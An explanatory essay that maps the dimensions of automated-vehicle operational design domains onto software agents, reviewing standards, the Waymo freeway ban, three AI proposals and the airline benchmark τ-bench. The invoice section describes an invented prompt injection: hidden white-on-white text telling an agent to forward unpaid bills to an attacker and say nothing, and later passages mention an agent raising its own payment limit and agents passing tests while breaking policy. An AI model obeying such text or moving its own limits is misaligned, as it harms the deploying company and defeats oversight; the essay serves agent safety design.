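# Mapping the dimensions of an operational design domain onto software agents

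## How a vehicle's operating domain is written, and what a software agent is

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions for which engineers have designed an automated driving system, including road types, weather, speeds and times of day. ASAM, an association that develops standards for vehicle testing, gives the example of a low-speed shuttle whose ODD might consist of fixed routes in a town, shared with pedestrians and cyclists. In another ASAM example, a system that takes over driving on motorways might be limited to divided four-lane roads in dry weather. Manufacturers write the ODD down so that testers, regulators and operators can work from one description of the conditions in which the vehicle can safely drive.

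Software agents have no agreed equivalent of an operational design domain. An agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools (functions that read from or act on something outside the model) and reading their results. Companies use agents to answer customers, change code and place orders, and the conditions vary between deployments much as roads and weather vary for vehicles. Developers may try an agent on refund requests in a test environment, and a month later the same agent may be working with a live payments account and a mailbox of messages from strangers.

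An agent's operating domain, the counterpart of a vehicle's ODD, would state the conditions for which developers designed and tested the agent. Researchers have already proposed applying the idea to AI systems. How much of it applies depends on details that a one-line definition leaves out, in particular how a condition's limits are set and what happens when a vehicle crosses them.

### The definition and the taxonomy

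Later standards reuse the definition in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. SAE, a professional society of engineers, first issued it in January 2014 and revised it in April 2021. J3016 defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". The conditions can concern the environment, the geography or the time of day, and they can require certain kinds of traffic or road to be present or absent. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British Standards Institution's glossary, quotes the definition from the 2018 edition, and FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, has the same wording from the 2021 edition.

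The mention of features matters because one car can have several. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the joint ISO and SAE International edition of J3016, describes one feature that drives in dense freeway traffic and needs a human driver again once the traffic clears, and another that, with nobody at the wheel, looks for a space in a designated car park. Each has its own ODD. An ODD records what engineers intended to build, not how well the vehicle performs.

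J3016 sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5. At level 3 the system does all the driving inside its ODD, but a person must be ready to take over. At level 4 the system can bring the vehicle to safety without a person's help, and at level 5 the ODD has no limits. The standards for writing an ODD therefore deal mainly with levels 3 and 4.

A definition alone leaves a manufacturer with a blank page. Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, supplied a hierarchy of attributes to fill it, an attribute being one condition with its permitted values, such as rainfall up to 10 mm/h. BSI published the document as PAS 1883:2020. The hierarchy has three branches:

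- **Scenery** covers whatever stays in place: zones such as school zones or geofenced areas, the drivable area with its lanes, signs, edges and surface, junctions, tunnels and bridges, buildings and street lights, and temporary structures such as roadworks.
- **Environmental conditions** cover weather, airborne particles (fog, dust, smoke, volcanic ash), light, and connectivity, meaning the radio and positioning signals a vehicle may depend on.
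- **Dynamic elements** cover the traffic, including parked cars and animals, and the automated vehicle itself.

Most weather and lighting attributes come with units. An author gives rainfall in millimetres per hour and must also state the time interval and area over which it is averaged, because rain varies within seconds and within tens of metres. Khastgir suggests bands, from light rain below 2.5 mm/h to a cloudburst above 100 mm/h. Wind needs an average, preferably over two to ten minutes, and a gust value, which is the peak of a three-second rolling mean. Daytime begins above 2,000 lux and night below 1 lux. Khastgir grades snow by visibility instead, because a meaningful snowfall rate is hard to measure and build-up on surfaces may cause more trouble than the rate of fall. Light snow leaves more than a kilometre of visibility and heavy snow less than half a kilometre.

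Three years later, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard ISO 34503, drew on the British scheme. ISO kept the three branches, made air temperature a separate weather attribute, and set rules for the format of an ODD statement, which PAS 1883:2020 had left outside its scope. BSI then rewrote its own document as a guide to applying ISO 34503, removing the content that the ISO standard had superseded. The new version, *Operational design domain* (BSI, 2025), was published on 13 March 2025 as PAS 1883:2025. BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain* lists its additions, which include detailed examples of how to describe wind and rainfall over space and time. Their inclusion suggests that even a measurable attribute is hard to describe.

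### The Capri trial

PAS 1883:2020 includes an ODD statement for a real trial, which the Capri project held off the public road at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. It comes in two forms, a checklist and a text built from sentences of the type "we allow" followed by a value. Together they amount to this:

| Attribute | Permitted | Ruled out or not listed |
|---|---|---|
| Drivable area | Shared space | Every class of public road, slip roads, parking |
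| Surface material | Segmented paving, uniform surfaces | Loose surfaces such as gravel |
| Surface condition | Wet ground, mirage, small depths of snow or standing water | Ice, flooding |
| Surface damage | Cracks, swells | Potholes, ruts |
| Wind | Up to 15 m/s | Anything stronger |
| Rain | Up to 10 mm/h | Anything heavier |
| Snowfall | Light and moderate | Heavy |
| Light | Day, night, cloud, artificial light | None |
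| Others present | Vulnerable road users, animals, non-motorised traffic | Cars and lorries |

Shared space is ground that vehicles share with pedestrians and cyclists, and choosing it determines much of the rest. Lanes, signs and edge markings are "not applicable" because a park path has none that matter. The weather limits are generous for a park shuttle, since meteorologists class wind of 15 m/s as near gale, and 10 mm/h is slightly above the threshold for heavy rain.

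The statement is short enough for a park manager to read in a minute, and someone with a rain gauge and an anemometer could check much of it. It also has gaps. The checklist accepts snow and standing water in "small depths only", with no figure for small, and the text version lists both as permitted without that limit. The rain limit has no interval or area, although the same document requires both. The statement also gives no speed for the vehicle, which Khastgir treats as a separate attribute. The trial's operators may well have had these figures elsewhere. Still, a limit given on one page of the standard's own example is missing from the next, and an author working on less tangible conditions will find it easy to make the same omission.

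### What the author of an ODD takes on

ISO requires an objective measurement for every attribute because a vehicle has to compare the conditions around it with the ODD while it drives. It can only do that with conditions that its sensors or an outside signal can determine. Where no good direct measure exists, the standards accept a proxy, such as the snow scale, provided people can apply it consistently.

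The author's second obligation, which is easier to overlook, is to account for everything a general attribute includes. An author who writes only "rainfall" has included cloudbursts. In ISO's example, a system can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm/h, so its author must specify that limit. Similarly, when an author names a zone, everything inside it belongs to the ODD unless expressly excluded. The manufacturer is therefore responsible for knowing what each general term covers.

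Attributes can also depend on one another. In ISO's example, a vehicle may travel at up to 70 km/h when it is dry but only 40 km/h when it rains, so the ODD's speed limit depends on the weather. Khastgir points out that a checklist handles such dependencies badly because each row stands alone, whereas a text description can include an exception such as a ban on motorways during rainfall. An ODD can also limit how long a condition is allowed to last, for example by permitting heavy rain for up to two minutes. The number of combinations grows quickly, and Khastgir warns developers to consider the joint effect of conditions that the taxonomy lists separately, such as heavy rain and a strong breeze.

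### Designed, target and current domains

ISO distinguishes three sets of conditions for an automated vehicle. The ODD specifies the conditions the vehicle was built for. The target operational domain is the set of real conditions it may meet where it is deployed. The current operational domain is the set of conditions around it at this moment. A city that wants a shuttle service can describe its streets, including winter conditions, as a target domain before any manufacturer bids, and then compare each bidder's ODD with it.

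ISO's text is inconsistent about whether the ODD or the target domain is normally larger. In one passage, the target domain is expected to often exceed the ODD, while in another the ODD is expected to cover the whole target domain. Either way, no ODD will list everything that can happen in a real place, so the designer must draw the boundary objectively and build in a response for when the vehicle reaches it. FAME lists both "target operational domain" and "current operational domain" as synonyms of ODD, but treating them as synonyms would remove the comparison that the response depends on.

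The response is called a fallback. In the joint ISO and SAE text, it begins when a failure stops the system from driving properly or when the vehicle leaves its ODD. It can end in a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the chance of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At level 3 a person may bring the vehicle to this state or take the wheel and drive on, while at level 4 the system must be able to reach it alone. ISO and SAE International give the example of a vehicle in a geofenced city centre that suffers a failure, switches on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and summons help. With less room or less working equipment, the vehicle may stop in its lane instead. The system may drive outside its ODD for a short time during the fallback, because the nearest safe place to stop may be there.

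ISO expects monitoring to predict when the vehicle will reach the boundary of its ODD, early enough for it to act. The vehicle can stop, ask a person on standby to take over, or switch to a degraded mode, such as a lower speed, that keeps it within its limits. Testers are to try the system inside the boundary, across it and beyond it, and to check that it refuses to engage where it should not. The California Department of Motor Vehicles also requires most manufacturers to certify at least 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads throughout the intended ODD before they can apply to deploy driverless cars in the state.

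### What counts as a condition, and who does not

An ODD describes some attributes of the vehicle as well as its surroundings. The vehicle's speed is one, and Khastgir allows authors to add its fixed route and its ability to change lanes or turn. Connectivity is also an attribute when the vehicle needs it to drive safely. Some vehicles cannot find their position or receive commands without a signal, so signal strength and interference become operating conditions, like fog.

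Khastgir and ISO both exclude drivers and dispatchers (the people who send vehicles out) from the ODD definition, and ask only that they understand and respect its limits. This exclusion is workable because, under J3016, the driving task includes steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing when and where to travel. A dispatcher who picks another destination inside the same area doesn't change the driving task.

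### A regulator narrows the road

Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes a much broader ODD than Capri's. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, submitted it in August 2026, and the DMV had last approved the contents in November 2025. Within a mapped area, the ODD covers every type of road that a taxi or delivery service can reach, including freeways, at every speed limit, at any hour, and in any rain or fog. Driverless operation stops only for widespread snow or ice on the road. Waymo reserves the right to tighten these parameters for some or all of its cars at various times, and it designed the cars to be able to reach a minimal risk condition when they meet anything outside the parameters in force.

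On 11 November 2026 the DMV ordered Waymo's driverless cars off California's freeways. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), three cars had driven into an active construction zone on Highway 101, despite restrictions and corrections after similar incidents, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles forming a blockade on Interstate 280. Waymo pointed out that there were no injuries or collisions. Before its cars can return to the freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations.

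Waymo's ODD statement excludes only snow and ice, so by ISO's rule for zones, the ODD included roadworks on freeways inside the mapped area. On that reading, the cars handled the roadworks badly while still inside their domain, and a fallback triggered only by leaving the domain offers no protection in such a case. The DMV responded by narrowing what it permits, which leaves the engineers' ODD unchanged but makes less of it usable. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. In practice, then, whether a Waymo car may use a freeway depends on the presence of a person, a condition the taxonomies exclude from the ODD.

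A permitted area can also shrink from one hour to the next. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces rules that let local emergency officials declare a temporary zone, which automated vehicles must leave and stay out of until the incident is over.

### An agent at work

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, makes it an agent by supplying tools, instructions, memory and permissions. In an invented example, an accounts clerk asks an agent to pay a joinery firm's October invoice if it matches the order.

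The harness assembles a single text containing the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool (here a mail search, a lookup for purchase orders and a function that schedules payments) and the clerk's request. The model reads this and produces a short structured passage that names the mail search and the words to look for. The model cannot run the search itself, so the harness recognises the passage as a tool call, checks that the agent has permission, runs the search, and appends the email it finds to the text. It then sends the whole text back to the model. On the next pass the model calls for the purchase order, and the harness fetches it. The invoice and the purchase order both show £4,200, so the model calls the payment function with that amount and the account number from the invoice. Depending on how the developer configured it, the harness either schedules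 the payment at once or waits for the clerk to approve it. The model then writes a sentence reporting that the job is done, and the run ends.

A session is one continuous run of this kind, together with the text it has accumulated. The model can take into account only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. Four steps on one invoice will fit easily, but the text from a year of invoices will eventually outgrow the window, and the harness will have to drop or summarise the older parts, possibly including an instruction that still applies. Apart from fuel and wear, a car stays the same over hours of driving, whereas an agent at its fortieth step is working from text that its previous thirty-nine steps largely produced.

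Now suppose that the email came from a fraudster who copied the firm's letterhead and added a sentence below the invoice in white letters on a white background. The sentence says that any assistant processing the invoice should also forward the company's list of unpaid bills to a certain address, and need not mention doing so. If the agent has a tool for sending mail, it may comply. This is prompt injection, which means placing text in what an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need a password or access to the harness, only a place to write text that the agent will later read, such as an email, a web page, a calendar entry or a comment in a code file.

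Injection is possible because the clerk's request and the stranger's email reach the model in the same form. The harness can mark the source of each passage, and developers train models to give outside text less authority, but the model's tendency to follow those marks is learned, and nothing in how it processes text enforces it. People fall for false invoices too, but the agent's weakness is more general because an attacker can use the injected sentence to request any action the agent's tools allow, even one unrelated to invoices.

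### The candidate pairs

Comparing the dimensions of a vehicle's operating domain with their likely counterparts for a software agent requires two more terms. The target system is the computer system that an agent's actions change. It may be a sandbox (isolated from everything else), staging (a rehearsal copy) or production (the live system). A counterparty is a person, organisation or other agent that the agent deals with but does not take orders from, such as the joinery firm.

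| Condition for a vehicle | Candidate for an agent | What would have to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | Task class | People can tell where one class of task ends as reliably as they can tell a motorway from a side street |
| The vehicle's speed and manoeuvres | Tool set | Adding or removing a tool changes the risk in a way that developers can predict |
| Zones with special rules | Data sensitivity | The agent or its harness can detect that it has entered the zone, and that it has left |
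| Closed site or public road | Target system | The agent really is where its developers believe it to be |
| Other road users | Counterparties | Testers can describe the range of behaviour an agent will meet |
| Length of route | Session length | Some unit (steps, hours, amount of text) tracks the decline in performance, if there is one |
| Road surface and connectivity | State of the tools | A fault shows in what the tool returns |

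These pairings are guesses about function. None follows from the vehicle standards, and each can fail in its own way. Some of the rules for writing an ODD seem likely to transfer easily. Under the rule on general attributes, an operating domain that lists "email" among the tools would cover deleting and forwarding messages as well as reading them, so a developer who meant only reading would have to write that. Dependencies also have obvious uses. An agent might be allowed to schedule payments without approval until it reads something from outside the company in that session, which has the same structure as allowing a vehicle to drive at 70 km/h in the dry and 40 in the rain.

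Other driving concepts may not fit agents. A car stopped on the shoulder is fairly safe, but an agent that stops halfway through moving records from one database to another may leave both unusable. Its minimal risk condition could therefore require further work, perhaps with the tool that has just failed. The exclusion of the dispatcher is even harder to carry over. A dispatcher chooses a destination and the task remains driving, whereas the person who instructs an agent sets the task itself and can change its class mid-session with a single sentence. The taxonomies also have no branch for an adversary who, unlike wind or rain, studies the limits of the domain and writes conditions to exploit them, as the author of the white-on-white sentence did.

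## Three proposals to define operating domains for AI systems

The idea of giving an AI system an operational design domain is older than most of today's software agents. Safety engineers, formal verification researchers and computer system designers have each adapted it to their own problem, and their versions have little in common. None of them started from the pairings of vehicle and agent conditions listed above, so their versions provide an independent check on that list.

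### Khlaaf's five categories

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes an ODD for AI systems in general. The security company Trail of Bits published the paper in March 2023, when the prominent examples of such systems were GPT-3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. It appeared on the preprint server arXiv in June 2026.

Khlaaf starts from how engineers rate a hazard, by its likelihood and the severity of the harm, both of which depend on where people use the system. A chatbot that invents a plausible number does little damage in a brainstorming session but may do a lot in a hospital. Auditors who test a general model's overall properties therefore learn little about its risk in either place, and there are too many possible applications to assess them all. Khlaaf concludes that nobody can assess a general model's risk without a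 stated operating envelope, and asks for a separate assessment for each intended use.

She draws a comparison with type certification in aviation, where authorities approve a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. There is no standard procedure for approving a generic vehicle in every domain, and she thinks it would be just as unproductive to insist on evaluating a general model for all conceivable tasks before assessing it for one. The comparison is persuasive about where to start, but less so about what happens after approval. An airliner can't take on a different function at a passenger's request, whereas a general model approved for drafting letters can still give medical advice. In this framework, the mitigations that assessors write for each hazard have to keep the model to its stated use.

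The taxonomy has five categories, which organisations can extend:

- **Application or domain** lists 17 fields, among them finance, law and human health.
- **Users and agents** covers people only, including end users, data owners, the people whom data describe, and humans "in the loop". The last group has nine possible roles, from correcting errors to being a "warm body".
- **Vector** means the part of the system through which harm can arise or spread, such as a sensor, the training data, the source code or an interface.
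- **Protected characteristics** lists 19 traits, such as age, disability, language and race.
- **Assets** covers what an organisation could lose, including data, computing power, tooling, money and staff.

An assessor chooses an application domain, works through the categories and their combinations, and records every hazard they reveal. In one of Khlaaf's entries, a skin cancer classifier was trained on images that underrepresent some groups, and the hazard arises when someone uses it on a patient who is not white. The entry lists human health as the application, training data as the vector and race as the protected characteristic. The effect is a higher risk of missed cancers, rated 2B (critical severity, probable occurrence). The assessor then adds mitigations, recalculates the rating and repeats the process until no undesirable risk remains. Khlaaf leaves methods for estimating likelihood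 to other researchers, so the "probable" rating is a judgement.

Khlaaf's categories are a checklist for finding hazards, which is also how the paper uses them. By the stricter usage described in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), they are not operating limits in the way that 10 mm/h of rain is. In that usage, an ODD consists of parameters with ranges, and a monitor can detect when the system has left them. "Race" in the skin cancer entry records who may suffer, but does not tell a clinic which patients it may use the classifier on. A limit would be something like "only skin tones for which the training set holds at least 5,000 images".

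An ODD can set numerical limits for software. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) defines an ODD for any computing system and gives the example of a simple networked device that supports 10 packets of data per second with interference of up to −30 dB. Text inputs can also have numerical limits if the task is narrow enough. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) describes a language model that reads an account of someone flipping a coin and works out how many times it was flipped. The ODD allows at most two flips in the input.

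The accounts agent in the invoice example falls somewhere between the coin and the skin clinic. An assessor using Khlaaf's categories would note finance as the application, input data as the vector and money as the asset, and would probably think of the false invoice within minutes. Someone would still have to write the sentence that the harness needs, such as "payments up to £5,000, to suppliers already on file", and the categories are most useful as a checklist just before this step.

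### A certified set of world states

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines the ODD mathematically, as a certified subset of the world states that an agent could reach during deployment. While the agent works, a program estimates the current state and classifies it as inside or outside the ODD. The same estimate must always produce the same classification, so that an auditor can reconstruct the decision later.

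Their running example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver tells it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check that the residents are well and have had enough to drink, bring water if needed, and leave people alone during rest periods. A language model turns this into a plan, which passes through three layers of checks:

1. The user layer examines the plan before the robot observes anything. It rejects a plan that forgets the water, enters a room during rest hours without permission, or crosses a bathroom with the cameras on.
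2. The operational layer compares the world with the ODD. Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so the layer blocks that visit. The corridor to Room 12 is dim but still inside the domain, provided the robot keeps below a set speed.
3. The functional layer acts while the robot moves. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limits the force of its arm as it hands over a glass. In Room 18 someone has moved the furniture, so it passes the problem back up.

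Each layer works under an assume-guarantee contract, guaranteeing a property if certain assumptions hold. The user layer guarantees that the plan visits only authorised rooms. The operational layer assumes this and guarantees that the robot stays in its domain, and the functional layer relies on both guarantees. Bensalem and colleagues consider separate checks necessary because the information arrives at different times; the plan alone, for example, cannot show whether Room 15 is free.

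The ODD has five dimensions. The first three in the table below follow the vehicle standards, and the other two cover the institution in which the agent works. Bensalem and colleagues work through only the robot example, so the last column is an extrapolation to the accounts agent.

| Dimension | What it covers for a robot | What might remain for an accounts agent |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Geometry, obstacles, dynamics | Nothing obvious |
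| Perceptual | Availability of sensors, visibility | Whether the mail search and order lookup return complete, current results |
| Contextual | Time of day, occupancy, access restrictions | Month-end closing, a frozen account, a test or live ledger |
| Governance | Authorisation regimes, policy zones | Who may approve a payment, and from which accounts |
| Social or normative | Restricted roles, privacy constraints | Payroll records that the clerk may not see |

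The agent may act only inside the domain. A separate autonomy envelope determines how freely it may act, and has three parts: the level of autonomy, the permitted actions and tools, and the maximum horizon, which is how far the agent may go before a checkpoint. When conditions worsen, the operational layer may only tighten the envelope or bring the agent to a minimal risk condition. For example, if the accounts agent reads an email from an unknown sender, it might have to ask before paying, lose the tool for sending mail, and have to stop for review after five more steps. This scheme places tools in the envelope, although they could reasonably be placed in the domain instead.

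### What the lower bound promises

The contracts lead to a simple calculation. If the three layers hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability that all of them hold is at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2,

or zero if that number is negative. Suppose each layer holds with probability 0.99. Each then fails in one run out of a hundred on average. In the worst case the failures never coincide, and something goes wrong in three runs out of a hundred, which leaves 0.97. Any overlap between the failures improves the result.

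The bound holds even if the layers don't fail independently. This is useful here because several layers may rely on the same language model, so a single misleading input could defeat them together. If the failures were independent, the exact figure would be 0.99³, or about 0.9703, which is very close to the cautious bound at this level of reliability.

The floor drops quickly when the layers are less reliable. Bensalem and colleagues assign the care robot's layers probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, which gives a floor of 0.77. If failing sensors reduce the operational layer's probability to 0.75, the floor falls to 0.62, and raising both of the other layers to 0.99 lifts it only to 0.73.

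These inputs are illustrative. Although the system is a robot, the input for its operational layer draws on a test of whether language models notice that a written query is off topic. The models missed 12.24% of plain queries and 70.72% of queries reworded to deceive them. Bensalem and colleagues assume that a purpose-built checker would do a little better than the models did on plain queries, and their 0.90 excludes adversarial conditions. The test is much more relevant to an agent that works with text. If such an agent's operational layer were no better than those models at catching disguised queries, the floor would fall from 0.77 to about 0.16. A well-designed checker should do better than that, but the 0.97 still depends heavily on who writes the agent's input.

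Measuring the probabilities is also difficult. Each step of a run depends on the steps before it, so the usual statistics for independent trials do not apply. A new version of the model requires new measurements. Bensalem and colleagues therefore present their bounds as a target for certification that no one can issue yet.

### An agent with no body

The functional layer is mainly about the robot, so it has less to cover in a payments agent, which has no arm and cannot collide with anyone. The argument for checking the plan in advance also weakens somewhat. Bensalem and colleagues base it on the claim that physical actions are generally irreversible while a plan is running, but software actions vary more. An agent can undo a change to a code file and may be able to cancel a scheduled payment, but nobody can recall an email once a stranger has read it. The case for an advance check therefore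 has to be made separately for each action.

Checking each step during the run still makes sense. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) treats a run as compliant with its "operational envelope" only if every step uses a permitted action, stays within permitted subject areas, maintains a set of conditions that must always hold, and follows the relevant regulations. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for companies deploying agents, replaces more of the physical terms. Its envelope specifies accounts, data, tools and counterparties, along with limits on resources and the length of the agent's mandate.

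Most of these conditions are permissions, which are in one respect easier to check than weather. A shuttle has to estimate rainfall from imperfect sensors, while a harness can look up exactly whether an account is frozen. The content the agent reads is harder to check because no such record exists for it.

### Tan's human-owned envelope

*Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, July 2026) treats the ODD as a question of ownership. It covers software such as databases, caches and schedulers whose code an AI keeps rewriting. Its central distinction is between making a decision and having the authority to change how the decision is made. In a cache, a small, fast store that must discard items to make room for new ones, discarding one item is a decision for ordinary code. The levels above that decision are the rule for choosing what to discard, the program that implements the rule, and the design of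 the whole system. The top level is the system's purpose, which might include a goal of completing 99.9% of requests within two milliseconds.

Tan calls a system "AI-native" if it meets four conditions. An AI must rewrite the programs and detect when they need rewriting. It must also control whether fixed code, a trained model or an agent handles each decision. Every rewrite must pass verification, and the system must have a non-AI fallback. Finally, people must keep ownership of the system's purpose, its objective and the rules it may never break. Tan equates this human-owned envelope with the ODD, and the AI has full authority to make revisions inside it and none outside. The fallback corresponds to the minimal risk condition because the system can then do no worse than its fallback. That holds only if the switch to the fallback is quick and reversible and leaves no corrupted data, which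 cannot be guaranteed when an agent is halfway through moving records.

The two envelopes contain different things, although Tan calls the correspondence with vehicles exact. A rain limit describes the surroundings, whereas a two-millisecond target describes a result that people want. The closest equivalent to weather in Tan's account is the workload, meaning the requests and conditions the system meets. A car responds to a change in conditions by stopping or slowing down, but Tan's system is supposed to detect that its tuning has stopped working and write itself a new program. Each new program changes the range of conditions the system can handle, so test results for the old program are weak evidence about the new one, and verification has to run again at every revision.

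The rule that a system may not move its own boundary carries over to agents more generally. Without it, an agent that can edit its own configuration might raise its payment limit to finish a task. *AI-GRACE* adds that a requested envelope is not authorised for deployment until there is technical evidence, permission under law and company policy, and someone who accepts the remaining risk. Still, Tan's version suits a database, whose purpose rarely changes, better than an assistant that receives a new purpose with every request. With an assistant, the developer, the employer and the clerk may each think they own the envelope.

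### The internet as a road

Sean Falconer, AI entrepreneur in residence at the software company Confluent, doubts that anyone can yet define an ODD for agents in general. Writing in VentureBeat, Falconer says that an ODD works well for a car on divided highways in clear weather, but that an agent's road is "the entire internet", where websites change overnight, companies withdraw the interfaces that programs depend on, and online communities change their norms. Without a clear digital ODD, Falconer argues, developers cannot offer the safety guarantees that are becoming standard for vehicles.

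Agents that browse freely are most problematic for the approach of Bensalem and colleagues, because their reachable world states include every page on the web, and nobody can certify a subset of those states by inspecting it. Khlaaf's approach is less affected because a hazard assessment needs only a stated use. Tan's envelope constrains the agent's goals and leaves its environment mostly unconstrained.

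Size alone, though, does not rule out an operating domain. Streets are also open-ended, and the vehicle standards allow for that. Much depends on how an author treats conditions the definition leaves unspecified. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) explains that ASAM's OpenODD format has a restrictive mode, which excludes anything unspecified, and a permissive mode, which includes it. A restrictive statement for a purchasing agent could name twelve supplier websites and exclude the rest of the internet in one line. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) takes the restrictive approach to actions. An agent may not take a consequential action that is neither permitted nor prohibited.

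The speed of change is a more serious problem. A gravel path in a park will probably still be gravel next month, while any of the twelve suppliers could redesign its order form tonight. The list would still be accurate, but the tests behind it would be out of date.

Falconer (2025), in *From fantasy to function*, proposes giving agents "bounded problems", with a limited set of tools, data sources and possible actions, particularly in finance, government and healthcare, where reliability is essential. Many organisations seem to have reached the same conclusion. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), conventional risk management requires a full list of what a system will do, and many agents never get beyond experiments because assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot characterise. Organisations usually respond by constraining the agent's actions until they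 fit a traditional assessment. This supports Khlaaf's claim that assessment needs an envelope, but the organisation gives up much of the generality that made the agent attractive. An alternative in the same work is to treat the agent like an apprentice and build up evidence over time, although nobody can hold an AI answerable for its mistakes.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes keeping more of that generality by drawing the boundary around actions instead of places. An action falls inside the "delegation envelope" if it passes four tests, covering its meaning, the evidence for it, the procedure and the institution's rules. The agent acts alone inside the envelope, must ask at the edge, and must escalate or abstain outside it. The accounts agent could then read an invoice from anywhere, but pay it only if the order matches and the supplier is on file. More severe actions require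 more confidence that they pass all four tests.

These tests are weakest where ordinary code can't apply them. Code can match two amounts, but deciding whether an email really expresses what a supplier wants usually takes another language model. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* deliberately avoids using neural networks to detect when a system has left its domain, because such a detector would need its own ODD. An agent's developers can avoid that regress when they test accounts, amounts and lists of websites, but mostly can't when they test the meaning of a text. The operating domain that is easiest to check will therefore be one that relies on meaning as little as possible.

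The table shows how far each proposal covers the seven candidate conditions from the comparison with vehicles. Bensalem and colleagues come closest to covering all seven, although several of their entries describe a building. Counterparties appear only as people who are present or affected, not as parties who write to the agent or bargain with it.

| Candidate condition | Khlaaf | Bensalem and colleagues | Tan |
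|---|---|---|---|
| Task class | Application domain, in 17 broad fields | Exclusions by type of task, set by the user layer | The system's purpose |
| Tool set | Tooling, as an asset to protect | Permitted actions and tools, in the autonomy envelope | Not included |
| Data sensitivity | Data as an asset; data subjects and owners | Privacy constraints | Not included |
| Target system | Not included | Access restrictions and policy zones, for physical places | Taken as given: the system that the AI rewrites |
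| Counterparties | People whom the system affects | Occupancy and restricted roles | Not included |
| Session length | Not included | Maximum horizon before a checkpoint | Not included |
| State of the tools | Infrastructure and maintenance, as sources of hazards | Availability of sensors | Not included |

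## Task classes: an airline service agent with a written policy

People usually describe an agent by its task, such as handling refunds or reviewing code, so task class is an obvious attribute for an operating domain. However, its permitted values are hard to choose. Khlaaf's 17 application fields are too broad, since an agent in finance could be paying invoices or recommending shares. An airline reservation agent is a much narrower case, and researchers have tested one for more than two years with a fixed set of tools and a written policy on what it may do.

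### The airline test

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built the test, *τ-bench*, at Sierra, a company that makes customer service agents. Their invented airline has a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Six of the agent's 13 tools change the database by booking or cancelling a reservation, altering its flights, passengers or bags, or sending the customer a travel certificate. Five others look up information, one does arithmetic and one transfers the conversation to a person. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see.

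The agent also receives the airline's policy. The *τ-bench* policy text, reproduced in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025), opens with the class of task, which is helping users book, modify or cancel flight reservations. Before making any change, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes from the user. It must refuse requests that break the policy, and transfer the user to a person if and only if it cannot handle the request with its own actions.

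The detailed rules are more arbitrary. Baggage allowance, for example, depends on the customer's membership tier and cabin, and the booking tool accepts any number of paid bags the agent enters. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the instructions of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, its success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. In a companion test involving an online shop, where the rules are closer to common sense, the rate fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. The label "airline reservations" evidently leaves out much of what the agent needs to know. An operating domain that used this label would also have to identify the policy, because the same request can have a different correct answer at another airline.

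A program scores each conversation by comparing the final database with the correct one and searching the agent's messages for facts that the customer needed. If either check fails, the score is zero. In one task on OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* leaderboard, a customer wants five business-class bookings downgraded and asks how much this saves. GPT-4o mini made all five changes correctly but scored zero because it told the customer $14,965 instead of $23,553.

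### What the scores measure

In 2024 the best model, GPT-4o, completed 35.2% of the airline tasks. On 20 November 2026 GPT-5.1 led OpenRouter's list for the updated test with 80.0%, and the next 19 entries scored within four points. Sierra reports that frontier models routinely exceed 80% on the airline, retail and telecom versions.

Some of the earlier failures came from errors in the test. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page, 24 of the original 50 airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys, contradictions in the policy and ambiguous descriptions. Corrected versions followed, including the one in Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026. The airline was invented for the test and had only a few pages of rules, so a real company should expect at least as much trouble writing down what its agent may do.

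A high score also doesn't show that the agent followed the policy. When the agent should refuse a request, it passes if it leaves the database unchanged, whatever its reason. GPT-4o mini, asked to cancel a cheap, uninsured ticket more than 24 hours after booking, refused in one run but in another cancelled the ticket and promised a $208 refund. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can skip the customer's confirmation and still pass. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline test, has a language model judge policy compliance but gives the result zero weight in the score.

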